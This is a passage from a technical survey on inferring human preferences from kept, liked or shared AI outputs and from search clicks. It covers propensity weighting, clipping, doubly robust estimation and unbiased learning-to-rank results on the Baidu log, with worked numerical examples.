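Inside a product, SAR holds in some settings. A log can include the prompt, the time, the image's position and the type of account. The time alone can be informative. McCormack and colleagues found a cluster of Christmas images, probably because of the season in which they collected the data. But the log doesn't record the user's purpose. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained classifiers to predict whether users had upscaled an image from a given grid, using equal numbers of upscaled and other cases, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The classifier that used the images was right 55.6% of the time, and the one that used the prompt 58.2%. Both were small models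 with little tuning, so better ones might be more accurate. The low accuracy doesn't disprove SAR, because some of the unexplained variation may be chance, but much of it could also come from purposes and tastes that the log doesn't show.

### Likes on posted images

Because people post selectively, a developer might use likes to learn which posted images people prefer. But a like is also a kind of keeping, and it has its own exposure problem because people can only like what the platform shows them. The platform shows some accounts to far more people than others.

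Chen and Zou divided the Twitter images into five equal groups by how closely they resembled human artworks. The least similar group received an average of 31.9 likes per image, 32% more than the 24.1 for the most similar group. Among accounts in the same broad range of follower numbers, the difference was 19%. When they measured similarity to ordinary web images instead, the same restriction reduced the difference from 26% to 10%. This rough correction for audience size removed between two-fifths and three-fifths of the apparent preference. The rest could still reflect recommendations, timing or differences between accounts within a range. Chen and Zou also warn against treating likes as a measure of artistic value, because many of the most-liked images in the least similar group were sexual anime pictures.

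View counts would allow a better correction, since dividing likes by views accounts for how many people had the chance to react. ShareChat preserves view counts for Perplexity but not for the other four chatbots. Even perfect view counts would correct only for exposure after posting, and would give no information about images that people liked but did not post.

### Whether the unkept pool is known

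Inside a product, the assumption that the full pool of candidates is known holds if the company stores every candidate along with its prompt and model version. Midjourney's public channels displayed all four images in each grid, so outsiders could recover the pool too, though they do not always use it. McCormack and colleagues captioned the upscaled images automatically and found that 22% showed a woman and 16% a man. They did not report the same figures for the images that users left, so it is unclear whether users favoured pictures of women or Midjourney produced many of them.

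Even a complete log describes only the product that generated it. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that users' prompts grew longer with successive attempts and included more stock phrases such as "highly detailed". Upscaled prompts differed from the others in the same way, averaging 16.7 words against 14.8. Users were partly adding details they had forgotten, but they may also have been learning what worked on Midjourney. The phrase "trending on artstation", which refers to a website for commercial artists, was the fourth most common in DiffusionDB in 2022. By late 2023 it had dropped out of the top ten on Midjourney, probably because users no longer needed it with newer models.

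The interface also affects how many different prompts people write. Torricelli and colleagues matched each Pick-a-Pic user with a Stable Diffusion user who had submitted a similar number of prompts. The Stable Diffusion users wrote 58 different prompts on average, compared with 8.7 for the Pick-a-Pic users, because Pick-a-Pic let people get new images with a click. So when the pool from one product is missing, a pool from another is a poor substitute.

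For public posts, the assumption fails. TWIGMA doesn't even include the original prompts, only captions that a model wrote from the images.

### Regenerating the missing pool

If the prompts survive, a researcher can run them through the same model again and treat the new outputs as the missing pool. Wu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *Ranking-based Preference Optimization for Diffusion Models from Implicit User Feedback*, use a similar idea to train image generators without any rejected images:

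1. Take a good image and its prompt.
2. Have the current model generate another image from the same prompt.
3. Adjust the model towards the good image and away from its own, stopping once the gap is large enough.
4. Repeat, regularly updating the model that supplies the comparison images.

Training requires only that the chosen images be better on average than the model's own, so some of the model's images can be good. On PickScore, an automatic measure of image preference, the trained model's images beat those of leading alternatives more than 70% of the time. Wu and colleagues suggest taking the good images from the top of a public ranking, a cleaner source than whatever people posted.

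The running example shows what regeneration can recover. Suppose people posted the 160 kept images with their prompts, and a researcher generates one new image from each prompt. Each new image is the same type as the kept one, either a portrait or a diagram. Assume that 30% of the new portraits are well lit and half of the new diagrams are clear, as in the original 1,000 images.

| | Posted | Regenerated | Posted ÷ regenerated |
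|---|---|---|---|
| Well-lit portraits | 75 | 30 | 2.5 |
| Other portraits | 25 | 70 | 0.36 |
| All portraits | 100 | 100 | 1 |
| Clear diagrams | 50 | 30 | 1.67 |
| Cluttered diagrams | 10 | 30 | 0.33 |
| All diagrams | 60 | 60 | 1 |

Among portraits, the ratio is seven times as high for well-lit images as for the others, which is correct because people like all the well-lit portraits and a seventh of the rest. The result for diagrams is also correct. But the ratios don't show how keeping rates differ between portraits and diagrams, because the researcher could use only the prompts behind posted images, and these already reflect people's decisions about what to post. To recover that difference, the researcher would need a sample of all the prompts people wrote, including those that led to nothing they posted.

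Comparisons within a type can also be biased. If some people write prompts that reliably produce well-lit portraits, those prompts will be overrepresented among the posts. The regenerated pool will then contain too many well-lit portraits, and people's preference for them will look weaker than it is. If the prompt completely determines the lighting, the regenerated images will match the posted ones in lighting, and people will appear to have no preference. Comparing images only within the same prompt avoids this error, but it can't measure preferences for features that the prompt fixes.

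Regeneration also requires the original model and settings. *JourneyDB* (2023) removed Midjourney's settings from its prompts, including the one that selects the model version, so that the prompts would work with other models. This makes them more useful for most research but less useful for rebuilding the pool. ShareChat records the model version for ChatGPT, Grok and Gemini but not for Perplexity or Claude. A chatbot that searches the web may give a different answer today because the web has changed. If someone retouched an image before posting it, the comparison will partly measure their editing.

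### Whether people keep items independently

Standard methods assume that keeping one output doesn't affect the chance of keeping another. This assumption fails in nearly every setting. A Midjourney user who upscales the best image in a grid has less reason to upscale the second best. Many users also revise a prompt until they get what they want, so they may not keep an acceptable image if a later attempt produces a better one.

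Pick-a-Pic creates a different kind of dependence. When a user picks one of two images, the site keeps it on the screen and replaces the other with a new image from the same prompt. Suppose an image with an appeal of 4 faces a series of new images, each with an appeal of 1. It has an 80% chance of winning each round, so if the user keeps going, it wins four times on average before it loses. A developer who counts each click as a separate kept item would then have four positive records, all from one person choosing the same image.

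Inside a product, where the log records which images the user chose between, a developer can handle much of this with the Bradley-Terry or Luce rule. On Pick-a-Pic, earlier choices determine which pair the user sees, but this doesn't matter as long as the user's decision depends only on the two images shown. Choices by the same person still reflect that person's tastes, so they provide less evidence than the same number of choices by different people.

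Public posts don't show how many outputs a person chose from. *We are not able to identify AI-generated images* (Pavão, 2025) asserts that people who share generated portraits usually pick the most realistic ones instead of posting their first attempt. This is plausible, but the paper gives no data on it.

The missing number matters a great deal. In the previous section's example, half of a generator's images were sharp, with four times the appeal of the blurred half, and people who chose among four candidates kept sharp ones 74% of the time. A researcher who sees this share among posted images, and regenerates the pool correctly, could reach very different conclusions:

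| Assumed number of candidates | Estimated appeal of sharp images relative to blurred ones |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 35 times |
| 4 | 4 times |
| Very many | 2.8 times |

All three assumptions rank sharp images first, so the order is safer than the size of the difference.

### Whether sharers resemble other users

According to Deng and colleagues, the main limitation of their ShareGPT data is that only some ChatGPT users installed the extension or chose to share anything. Programming was the most prominent topic in those conversations, but it accounts for a relatively small share of messages according to FlowingData's *what people use chatgpt for* (2025), a summary of OpenAI's study of ChatGPT use. That study classed 49% of messages as asking for information or advice, 40% as getting a task done and 11% as personal expression. Timing may explain part of the difference, because ShareGPT's conversations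 date from ChatGPT's first months, when programmers probably made up a larger share of its users.

The public data don't allow a demographic comparison between people who share conversations and chatbot users in general. De Vynck, in *ChatGPT's most searched*, reports OpenAI's findings that most ChatGPT users are women and that people aged 18 to 25 account for nearly half of the conversations studied. Nobody has published matching figures for the people who shared the conversations in ShareGPT or ShareChat. ShareChat doesn't show how many people shared conversations for four of its five chatbots. The conclusion that the assumption fails for public posting therefore rests on indirect evidence.

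WildChat's users are not typical either. Mireshghallah and colleagues point out that free, anonymous access may attract people with sensitive or forbidden requests. A few heavy users also affect the totals. Story writing was the most common task in a random sample of conversations, but explanation was the most common when the sample included only one conversation per IP address. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which uses a later version with 4.8 million conversations, identifies large numbers of templated prompts that appear to come from software, and so excludes everything from September 2024 onwards from its main analysis. Therefore, what people choose to share can't fully explain the differences between WildChat and shared chats.

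Inside a product, the log can cover everyone, including people who never keep anything, so the assumption holds in some settings. Heavy users can still dominate. In Don-Yehiya and colleagues' cleaned data, users wrote 5.58 prompts each on average, with a standard deviation of 20.52. The average prompt therefore came from someone who had written

5.58 + 20.52²/5.58 ≈ 81 prompts.

A model trained with equal weight on every prompt would mostly learn the preferences of these enthusiasts. A company can correct for this by giving each user the same total weight, but this is impossible if a dataset of public posts doesn't identify its users.

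### Verdicts for each assumption

| Assumption | Methods that need it | Keeping inside a product | Public posting |
|---|---|---|---|
| People liked what they kept | All methods that treat keeping as liking times propensity | Holds, apparently with few exceptions | Holds in some settings; doubtful for chats |
| All liked items have the same propensity (SCAR) | Elkan and Noto's classifier; unbiased and non-negative PU learning | Holds in some settings, mainly within a batch | Fails |
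| Every liked item could enter the record (positivity) | IPS | Holds for outputs that users see | Fails |
| Propensity depends only on recorded features (SAR) | IPS; EM; ImplicitRM | Holds in some settings | Fails |
| The unkept pool is known | PU learning; joint estimation | Holds if the log stores every candidate | Fails; regeneration can restore comparisons within a prompt |
| People keep items independently | Standard PU learning | Fails, but a model of the choice can correct for much of it | Fails |
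| Sharers resemble other users | Any method whose results a developer applies to all users, including direct training | Holds in some settings | Fails, on indirect evidence |

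## What goes wrong when the propensity is wrong

Most corrections for selective keeping divide by a propensity. Nobody can measure it well for public posts, and even inside a product it is an estimate. Errors in the propensity do the most harm when they differ between kinds of output.

### How the error enters the estimate

People keep an output x with probability y(x) · e(x). A developer who takes the propensity to be ê(x) counts each kept x as 1/ê(x) liked ones, so the expected estimate of liking is

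y(x) · e(x) · 1/ê(x) = y(x) · [e(x)/ê(x)].

If every estimated propensity is half its true value, every preference estimate doubles and the ranking stays the same. An error that varies with content can change the ranking. In the running example, people like diagrams 1.5 times as often as portraits, so portraits wrongly rank first when their ratio of true to estimated propensity, e/ê, is more than 1.5 times the ratio for diagrams.

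| Assumed propensity, portraits | Assumed propensity, diagrams | Estimated liking, portraits | Estimated liking, diagrams |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (correct) | 0.20 (correct) | 40% | 60% |
| 1.00 | 0.40 | 20% | 30% |
| 0.50 | 0.05 | 40% | 240% |
| 0.50 | 0.40 | 40% | 30% |
| 0.25 | 0.20 | 80% | 60% |

The second row has the wrong scale but the right order, because both propensities are twice their true values. The last two rows reverse the order, although each has only one wrong propensity, off by only a factor of two. In *Recommendations as Treatments*, Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues (2016) derive the equivalent result for the average error of a recommender system, where each item's contribution is multiplied by the ratio of its true propensity to its assumed one.

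### Propensities that are too low

If a developer takes the diagrams' propensity to be 0.05 instead of 0.2, the 60 kept diagrams imply that people liked 1,200 diagrams, when they were shown only 500. The impossible total reveals the mistake, and the order happens to be right. Taking the portraits' propensity to be 0.25 is more dangerous, because it implies that people liked 400 of the 500 portraits, which is believable, and it wrongly puts portraits first.

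Underestimating the propensity can also cause larger errors than overestimating it by the same factor. If users liked 300 diagrams, a propensity set at a quarter of its true value adds 900 to the estimate, while one set at four times its true value removes 225. The error from an overestimate can't exceed the true total, but the error from an underestimate has no upper limit.

### Outputs that nobody posts

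If e(x) is zero, people keep no examples of x, and the estimate is zero whatever propensity the developer assumes. Suppose a chatbot drafts 100 replies to confidential emails. If people like 80 of them but can't post any, the developer will estimate that they like none.

A tiny propensity is hardly better in practice. If people posted one in 1,000 of the drafts they liked, there would be a 92% chance that the record contained none of the 80 they liked. If someone did post one, correct weighting would count it as 1,000 liked drafts, even though there were only 100 drafts in total. The estimate would be right on average over many such records, but the developer has only one.

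Oosterhuis (2022), in *Doubly-Robust Estimation for Correcting Position-Bias in Click Feedback*, makes a related criticism of IPS in search, that it treats results without clicks as completely irrelevant, even those the search engine never displayed. If people never post a type of output, a developer has to collect ratings of it or leave open how much people like it.

### Strong feelings and mild ones

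People may be more likely to post something they love than something they mildly like. Suppose a generator makes 100 surreal images and 100 landscapes. People love 40 of the surreal images and dislike the rest, and they mildly like 70 of the landscapes. They post half of the images they love (20 surreal images) and a tenth of those they mildly like (7 landscapes).

The average propensity is 27/110, or about 25%. Dividing by it gives estimates of 81 liked surreal images and 29 liked landscapes, so the surreal images wrongly come first. A developer who values strong reactions may accept that ranking, but it doesn't show which images more people like. Separate propensities for the two styles would fix this example, but they wouldn't help when people feel differently about images of the same style, because the log doesn't record how strongly anyone felt.

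Schnabel and colleagues simulated a similar problem using a complete set of film ratings. They made high ratings more likely to enter the record and revealed 5% of all ratings. One set of predictions wrongly gave five stars to some films that users had rated one star. Another wrongly gave five stars to the same number of films rated four stars, so its errors were much smaller.

| | Mistakes on one-star films | Mistakes on four-star films |
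|---|---|---|
| True average error, in stars | 0.102 | 0.026 |
| Average over recorded ratings | 0.011 | 0.173 |
| Average weighted by correct propensities | 0.102 | 0.026 |

The unweighted average made the worse predictions look better because one-star ratings were rarely recorded. Weighting solved the problem, but the propensities depended on the ratings, which were available for every recorded film. A record of kept outputs has no ratings, so a developer can't calculate such weights from it.

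### Kept items that people did not like

If people keep a disliked output with probability f(x), the expected estimate becomes

[y(x) · e(x) + (1 − y(x)) · f(x)] / ê(x).

The second term can be very large when the propensity is small. Suppose a generator makes 500 posters with garbled text, and people like 50 of them and dislike 450. They keep 2% of each group, which is one poster they like and nine they keep as jokes. The correct propensity gives each of these ten posters a weight of 50, so the estimate is that people like all 500.

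Mistaken clicks did less harm in the search model of Joachims and colleagues because users made them only on results they had examined. Positions that users rarely examined received few mistaken clicks, so the ratio f/ê was the same at every position. Outputs kept as jokes or by accident, however, may not become rarer when people have less reason to keep the outputs they like.

### Variance and clipping

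Even correct propensities give unreliable estimates when they are small. For n outputs of one kind, with a keeping rate k, the standard error of the estimated liking rate is

√[k(1 − k)/n] / e.

This is under 4 percentage points for the 500 portraits and about 7 for the 500 diagrams. If people kept only 2% of the diagrams they liked, it would be 24.

A few small propensities can dominate the result. Schnabel and colleagues prove a limit on how far an IPS estimate is likely to be from the truth. For items with equal losses, this limit grows with the square root of the sum of the squared weights, where each weight is 1 divided by the propensity. If 100 items all have a propensity of 0.2, the squared weights add up to 2,500. Lowering one item's propensity to 0.01 raises the sum to 12,475 and more than doubles the limit.

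Clipping limits the weights by replacing every propensity below a threshold τ with τ itself:

clipped propensity = max{ê(x), τ}.

If the developer wrongly sets the diagrams' propensity to 0.05, clipping it at 0.25 gives an estimate of 60/0.25 = 240 liked diagrams, or 48%. This is below the true 60% but above the 40% for portraits, so diagrams still rank first. But clipping above 0.30 would put portraits first, and clipping at 0.50 would give every kept image the same weight.

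The earlier formula also gives the bias from clipping, with the clipped value in place of ê. *Unbiased Learning for the Causal Effect of Recommendation* (2020) gives a similar derivation for recommender systems. Whether the bias is worth accepting depends on the amount of data. Suppose people keep 2% of the diagrams they like, and the developer knows this but clips at 4%. Clipping halves both the expected estimate, from 60% to 30%, and the standard error. With 50 diagrams, the typical error (the root mean square) falls from 77 percentage points to 49, although neither estimate is much use. With 5,000 diagrams, it rises from 8 points to 30.

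Oosterhuis observes that clipping often reduces variance much more than it increases bias, and that methods known as unbiased are therefore often biased in practice. The clipping threshold is difficult to choose because unclipped weights give noisy estimates, which is also why clipping is necessary. Joachims and colleagues chose the threshold using scores computed from a separate set of clicks with unclipped weights. When data were scarce, these scores were too noisy to reliably select equal weights, which worked better.

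Dividing the weighted total by the sum of the weights instead of the number of items also reduces variance. In one of Schnabel and colleagues' tests, this cut the standard deviation from 0.031 to 0.012. But it can't estimate how many outputs people like from a record of kept outputs, because if every item in the record is liked, the weighted share of liked items is always 100%.

### Testing wrong propensities on simulated clicks

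Joachims and colleagues tested what happens when a ranker learns with the wrong propensities. Their simulated users examined position k with probability (1/k)^η, where η controls how quickly attention falls. They generated 170,000 clicks with η = 1, then trained rankers that assumed other values. These are the consequences for a click in tenth place:

| Assumed η | Assumed propensity | Weight of the click |
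|---|---|---|
| 0 (no position bias) | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 0.32 | 3.2 |
| 1 (correct) | 0.10 | 10 |
| 1.5 | 0.03 | 32 |

Assuming too small an η overestimates the small propensities, but it still gave much better rankings than ignoring position bias. Assuming too large an η could do harm. Schnabel and colleagues similarly conclude from theory that overestimating small propensities can improve learning if it reduces variance by more than it adds bias.

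These results support cautious weights, but the errors in the experiment were about position and followed the same curve for every document. When errors depend on content, caution can be harmful. In the running example, doubling the diagrams' propensity to 0.40 is a cautious error that depends on content, and it puts portraits first.

### Doubly robust estimation

Doubly robust estimation adds a second source of information, a model that predicts the chance of liking, ŷ(x), for every item. The standard version corrects these predictions using the items whose true value the developer has observed:

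estimate = ŷ + (o/ê) · (true value − ŷ),

where o is 1 if the developer observed the value and 0 if not. With e as the chance of observing it, the expected error is

(e/ê − 1) · (y − ŷ).

Because the two errors multiply, the estimate is right on average if either the propensity or the prediction is correct. If both are wrong, the estimate is worse on average than the prediction alone whenever the assumed propensity is less than half the true one. Suppose the true liking rate is 60%, the prediction is 50%, and the assumed propensity is 0.05 when the true one is 0.2. The expected estimate is 50% + 4 × 10% = 90%, which is off by 30 points, while the prediction alone is off by 10.

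A record of kept outputs doesn't fit this version, because the developer can't tell what a missing record means. Oosterhuis solves the corresponding problem for clicks by using the expected chance of examination instead of the unobserved fact. Leaving out trust bias, the estimate for one item is

ŷ + (kept − ê · ŷ)/w,

where kept is 1 or 0, ê is the propensity at the position where the item appeared, and w is the average propensity over all the positions where the system might have put it, raised to τ if it is lower. When w equals ê, the two ŷ terms cancel and leave kept/ê, which is ordinary IPS. The prediction therefore helps only when the two differ.

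Clipping is one such case. If the correct propensity for diagrams is 0.2, the clipping threshold is 0.25 and the prediction is 50%, the method's expected estimate is 58%, compared with 48% from clipped IPS. An item the system never displayed gets its predicted value instead of zero. In Oosterhuis's simulations with five visible results, the method needed fewer than a million logged interactions to match what IPS achieved with a billion.

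Even a perfect prediction doesn't correct for a wrong ê. If the developer takes the diagrams' propensity to be 0.05 and clips at 0.25, a correct prediction of 60% gives an expected estimate of 60% + (12% − 3%)/0.25 = 96%. This version protects against errors in estimating how often the system displayed an item and against bias from clipping, but not against errors in estimating how often people keep what they like. If the developer also trains the prediction with weights based on the same ê, a wrong propensity distorts both the prediction and the correction added to it.

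Wang and colleagues compared ImplicitRM with baselines that included a standard doubly robust method. That method had a lower R² than an uncorrected model on HelpSteer (0.103 against 0.118) and PKU-SafeRLHF (0.501 against 0.554), but a higher one on UltraFeedback (0.231 against 0.146). They argue that such methods do poorly because they have to treat unkept responses as disliked, which would make the predictions wrong as well.

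The protection is more convincing when part of the data comes from an experiment. *Optimizing Language Models for Human Preferences is a Causal Inference Problem* (Lin, Ben-Michael and Morency, 2024) combines texts that researchers assigned to readers at random with a model that predicts readers' responses. Each text's weight is the probability that the new language model would write it, divided by the probability that the experiment would assign it. Random assignment makes the second probability known in principle, so the predictions can come from biased data.

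To test this, Lin and colleagues used an experiment in which people read short texts about the Hong Kong protests and rated how far the United States should support Hong Kong. They trained the prediction model on ratings with the sign reversed, so it learned the opposite of the truth. Across 600 comparisons judged by GPT-4, a method that relied only on predictions did significantly worse than when it had correct ratings. The doubly robust method improved somewhat, which they do not explain. GPT-4 agreed with human judges only slightly, but about as much as the human judges agreed with each other. The other half of the doubly robust method still used correct ratings from a randomized experiment, whereas a record of what people chose to keep contains no random assignment.

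### How the logging policy amplifies errors

The logging policy, the system that decided what people saw, can make a wrong model worse. Hager and colleagues studied this in two-tower models, which score relevance and position separately. Earlier studies had found that these models ranked results less well when the clicks came from a better search engine.

Training brings the model's average prediction error to zero for each document and each position, with more weight on placements that the logging policy chose often. If the model can describe users' behaviour exactly, it has no errors to average, so the weights make no difference. Hager and colleagues prove that the logging policy then adds no bias, provided that the model is identifiable from the data. If the model can't describe the behaviour exactly, the weights affect how its errors are distributed across placements.

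Suppose users look at first and fourth place equally often, and click 80% of good results and 20% of poor ones. The ranker fills first place with good results 90% of the time and fourth place 10% of the time, so the click rates are 74% and 26%. A model that doesn't account for result quality will attribute the difference to position and estimate that users examine fourth place only a third as often as first. If the results were randomly shuffled between the two places, both click rates would be 50%, and the same model would correctly estimate that users examine both places equally often.

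Hager and colleagues again simulated clicks on their Bing data, which cover about 31,500 queries with 136 features for each result. They trained a strong ranker to act as the logging policy and replaced its ranking with a random one in a chosen share of searches. They then compared each model's position scores with the true ones. They made the models wrong in three ways:

- They trained a linear model of relevance on clicks that followed a nonlinear one.
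- They gave the model only 100 of the 136 features that the logging policy used.
- They made the logging policy sort results by expert ratings, which the features can't fully predict.

In all three cases, the position scores were further from the truth when fewer searches had random rankings. The bias was just as strong when the logging policy put the worst results first, so it came from the uneven placement, not the quality of the ranking. Some error remained even with completely random rankings, because the models were still wrong. The third case also explains part of the earlier findings, since some of those studies simulated good search engines by sorting results by expert ratings. When Hager and colleagues used a trained ranker instead, the effect was much smaller.

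Hager and colleagues weight each example by one over the probability that the logging policy would put that document in that position, which they estimate by counting how often it did so. When the data included some random rankings, the weighted models reached the same position scores whatever the logging policy, although these scores still contained the models' own error. Without any random rankings, the weighting had no effect, because each document appeared in only one position. They therefore recommend correcting the model first, and checking whether its prediction errors vary with where the logging policy places items.

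### From a wrong estimate to a worse model

A reward model passes these errors on to any model trained against it. Such training typically multiplies the original probability of each output by exp(r/β), where r is the reward and β limits how far the model moves from its original behavior. If r is the estimated chance of liking, a propensity that is too low for some kind of output inflates its reward, and the trained model produces more of it.

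Suppose a developer mistakenly halves the portraits' propensity, so the estimates are 80% for portraits and 60% for diagrams. The generator starts with equal numbers of each, and β is 0.1.

| | Before training | After training, wrong propensity | After training, correct propensities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of portraits | 50% | 88% | 12% |
| Average reward under the propensities used | 70% or 50% | 78% | 58% |
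| Share of images people like | 50% | 42% | 58% |

With the wrong propensity, the average reward rises from 70% to 78% while the share of images people like falls from 50% to 42%. A developer who watched only the reward would think training had worked.

Training also favors the outputs whose propensities are most underestimated. For example, if people like 20 kinds of image equally often but the assumed propensities are off by varying amounts, the kind with the largest underestimate gets the highest reward. If the developer instead repeatedly retrains on weighted kept outputs, the error acts like an extra reward of log[e(x)/ê(x)] in every round.

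In the ImplicitRM experiments, more accurate reward models led to safer language models. But the experiments don't test this kind of error, because every liked response in the simulated log had the same propensity.

### Experiments with biased observational data

*Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* (Loghmani, 2025) shows how a trained model can exaggerate such an error. On the website Academia Stack Exchange, answers posted on Mondays get higher scores than those posted on Fridays. Questions posted on Mondays also get higher scores and more views, so the cause is probably that more people visit early in the week. Loghmani added "Happy Monday!" to the start of every Monday answer and trained a language model on the resulting data. The model then answered 3,000 new questions, and the table gives the share of its answers that contained each word.

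| | "Happy" | "Monday" |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.1% | 0.1% |
| After training to imitate the answers | 13.7% | 9.1% |
| After DPO on pairs of higher- and lower-scored answers | 21.2% | 11.8% |

Imitation roughly reproduced the phrase's frequency in the data, about one answer in seven. DPO made it more common, because answers containing it tended to score higher. Comparing raw scores assumes that answers are equally likely to attract votes every day, which underestimates their chance on Mondays.

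A second experiment used headlines from the news site Upworthy, which had compared alternatives in randomised tests. Loghmani kept one headline from each test to imitate an ordinary log. A model trained on this log gave the better of two headlines a higher score 74% of the time, compared with 82% for a model trained on the tests themselves. The log was useful despite its biases, and part of the gap may be because it had only about a quarter as many headlines. But it was a poor basis for choosing the model's settings. One setting is the strength of regularisation, which discourages a model from fitting the data too closely. The best value was 50,000 when judged on the randomised comparisons, but 18,000 when judged on the log.

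Loghmani's proposed remedy, DeconfoundLM, estimates how much a recorded outside influence contributes to the outcome and subtracts that contribution before training the reward model. The experiments estimate the contribution with an instrumental variable, something that shifts the outside influence but is otherwise unrelated to the quality of the text.

The test used sports headlines with simulated performance, equal to how positive the headline was plus a tenth of the topic's popularity plus noise. Teams from the East Coast were the most popular. In one version, popularity didn't depend on the headline's sentiment. In the other, it fell so sharply as sentiment rose that positive headlines performed slightly worse overall, even though sentiment itself still helped. Each trained model wrote 3,000 headlines:

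| Reward used in training | Sentiment, unrelated popularity | East Coast mentions | Sentiment, related popularity | East Coast mentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.450 | 696 | 0.450 | 696 |
| Sentiment plus noise | 0.881 | 466 | 0.881 | 466 |
| Recorded performance | 0.727 | 1,190 | 0.493 | 1,119 |
| Performance, with popularity as an extra input | 0.822 | 499 | 0.521 | 808 |
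| DeconfoundLM | 0.842 | 531 | 0.850 | 490 |

Training on recorded performance made the model mention East Coast teams far more often, as would be expected from an inflated reward. Giving the reward model the popularity figures was nearly enough when popularity was unrelated to sentiment, but it failed when the two were related. DeconfoundLM worked in both cases. The workshop version of *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* reports that when popularity and sentiment were related, DeconfoundLM scored more than 16% higher than the alternatives, including ODIN, a method for removing the effect of response length from rewards.

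Pairwise comparisons of responses can have the same problem. Le, Nguyen and colleagues find in *Causal Direct Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* that DPO inherits bias from influences such as topic, style and users' goals, and propose a correction based on causal inference.

DeconfoundLM's simulation was a favourable case because the outside influence was recorded and simply added to the outcome. In a record of kept outputs, the propensity multiplies the chance of liking, so a developer would have to take logarithms before subtracting it, using log k(x) = log y(x) + log e(x). They would also need a suitable instrument, such as the free saving for a random group described earlier.

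## Whether corrections help on real logs

Most of the tests so far used simulated users who behaved as the method assumed. In one exception, the live test by Joachims and colleagues, users preferred a corrected ranking, but the test ran on a single small search engine. The largest public test uses logs from Baidu, a Chinese search engine with far more users, and its results are much less encouraging.

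### The Baidu log

Zou, Mao and colleagues (2022), in *A Large Scale Search Dataset for Unbiased Learning to Rank*, released 1.2 billion Baidu search sessions sampled at random in April 2022. The log records the results displayed (usually ten), their positions, which ones users clicked, and details such as a result's height on the screen. Experts also rated 397,572 results for 7,008 queries on a scale from 0 (useless or outdated) to 4 (relevant, timely and authoritative), so that rankers could be judged without relying on clicks.

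Zou and colleagues used five methods to train the same language model on the clicks. They scored each version with DCG@10, which adds up credit for the ratings of the top ten results and gives less credit further down the list. A result in third place counts half as much as one in first.

| Training method | DCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Clicks without correction (naive) | 6.170 |
| Expectation-maximisation | 6.177 |
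| IPS | 6.194 |
| Pairwise debiasing | 6.214 |
| Dual learning | 6.236 |

The largest improvement, 0.066, is about half the naive model's standard deviation across five runs. Dual learning did better on frequent queries, scoring 9.147 against 8.812, but not on rare ones. Zou and colleagues suggest that clicks on a good search engine lack the simple, strong bias built into simulations, so standard methods correct too much.

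### Faults in the first comparison

In *Unbiased Learning to Rank Meets Reality*, Hager, Deffayet and colleagues (2024) found that putting the rated results in random order scores about 6.69, which is better than all five models. The comparison is therefore weak evidence about whether corrections help a working ranker.

They found other faults too. The IPS model used propensities copied from a software library instead of estimating them from Baidu's log. About a fifth of the documents were placeholders, such as a box showing what other people had searched for. Most of the methods also used a pointwise loss, which judges each result separately, so the comparison did not show how corrections would work with better losses.

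Hager and colleagues removed the placeholders, trained new language models and estimated propensities from a sample of 1.8 million sessions. They tuned every method and compared each correction with an uncorrected model that used the same loss. A listwise loss compares all the results on a page, while LambdaRank compares pairs and gives more weight to those that most affect the ranking score. These are the results for rankers built on the new language model's features:

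| Loss | Correction | DCG@10 | Click prediction error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | None | 7.546 | 0.221 |
| Pointwise | Two-tower | 7.639 | 0.213 |
| Pointwise | Expectation-maximisation | 7.657 | 0.215 |
| Pointwise | IPS | 7.436 | 0.214 |
| Listwise | None | 7.844 | – |
| Listwise | IPS | 7.885 | – |
| Listwise | Dual learning | 7.890 | – |
| LambdaRank | None | 8.233 | – |
| LambdaRank | Pairwise debiasing | 8.216 | – |

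Dual learning's improvement was statistically significant but tiny, and pointwise IPS was significantly worse than no correction. The choice of loss and features mattered far more. Without any correction, switching from the pointwise loss to LambdaRank added 0.69 to the score, and replacing the original language model's features with the new ones added 1.44 to the naive pointwise score.

Corrections had larger effects when Hager and colleagues applied them while training the language model itself, but they often made results worse. The two-tower method raised the pointwise score from 7.251 to 7.456. With the listwise loss, dual learning lowered the score from 8.478 to 7.802, and IPS lowered it to 7.450.

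### Better click predictions without better rankings

All three pointwise corrections predicted clicks better than the naive model. The error in the table is the average of −log(p), where p is the probability the model gave to what the user did, so lower is better. A two-tower model can reduce this error by learning that people click the first result more often than the tenth, and the improvement can disappear when the developer discards the position tower. Accurate click predictions are therefore weak evidence that a model has learned what people like.

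BM25, a formula from the 1990s that scores documents by how well their words match the query, did better than every model trained on clicks, reaching 9.544 with its default settings. Hager and colleagues also gave BM25 scores to some of their models as an input, but the best of these scored only 7.810 after training on clicks, so training had moved them away from a signal that agreed well with the experts.

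### Baidu's logging policy

A logging policy that already puts the best results first can mislead two-tower models, which might explain the poor results. De Haan and Hager (2024), in *Understanding the Effects of the Baidu-ULTR Logging Policy on Two-Tower Models*, tested this by training a model to reproduce Baidu's rankings. They then compared several rankers on the expert ratings, using nDCG@10, the version of the score that runs from 0 to 1:

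| Ranker | nDCG@10 |
|---|---|
| Random order | 0.317 |
| Imitation of Baidu's ranker | 0.353 |
| Naive | 0.366 |
| Two-tower | 0.375 |
| Two-tower with dropout | 0.369 |
| Two-tower with backdoor adjustment | 0.366 |
| Trained on expert ratings | 0.539 |

The imitation beat random order, so position and relevance probably are linked in the log. But two remedies for this problem made the two-tower model slightly worse. Dropout randomly switches off the position part during training, and backdoor adjustment is meant to remove the logging policy's influence from the position estimates. The two-tower model also did no worse on queries that the imitation ranked well, where the problem should have been greatest.

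The model trained on expert ratings performed far better than the click-trained models, even though they learned from about ten times as many query-document pairs. Correcting the clicks closed only about 5% of the gap between the naive model and the expert-trained one.

### A gain from query-level propensities

Yu, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Unbiased Learning to Rank with Query-Level Click Propensity Estimation*, argue that the position-based model leaves out an important part of users' behaviour. About two-thirds of Baidu sessions with clicks have exactly one, and only 1.2% have more than two. Users often see several good results, click one and stop. Yu and colleagues therefore add a third factor:

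P(click) = P(examined) · P(relevant) · P(the list of results receives a click).

Their method, DualIPW, divides each click by the first and third factors. They expect lists full of good results to be more likely to get a click, so the method gives those lists less weight. This reduces the harm from treating good results as bad when users didn't click them because they had already found what they needed.

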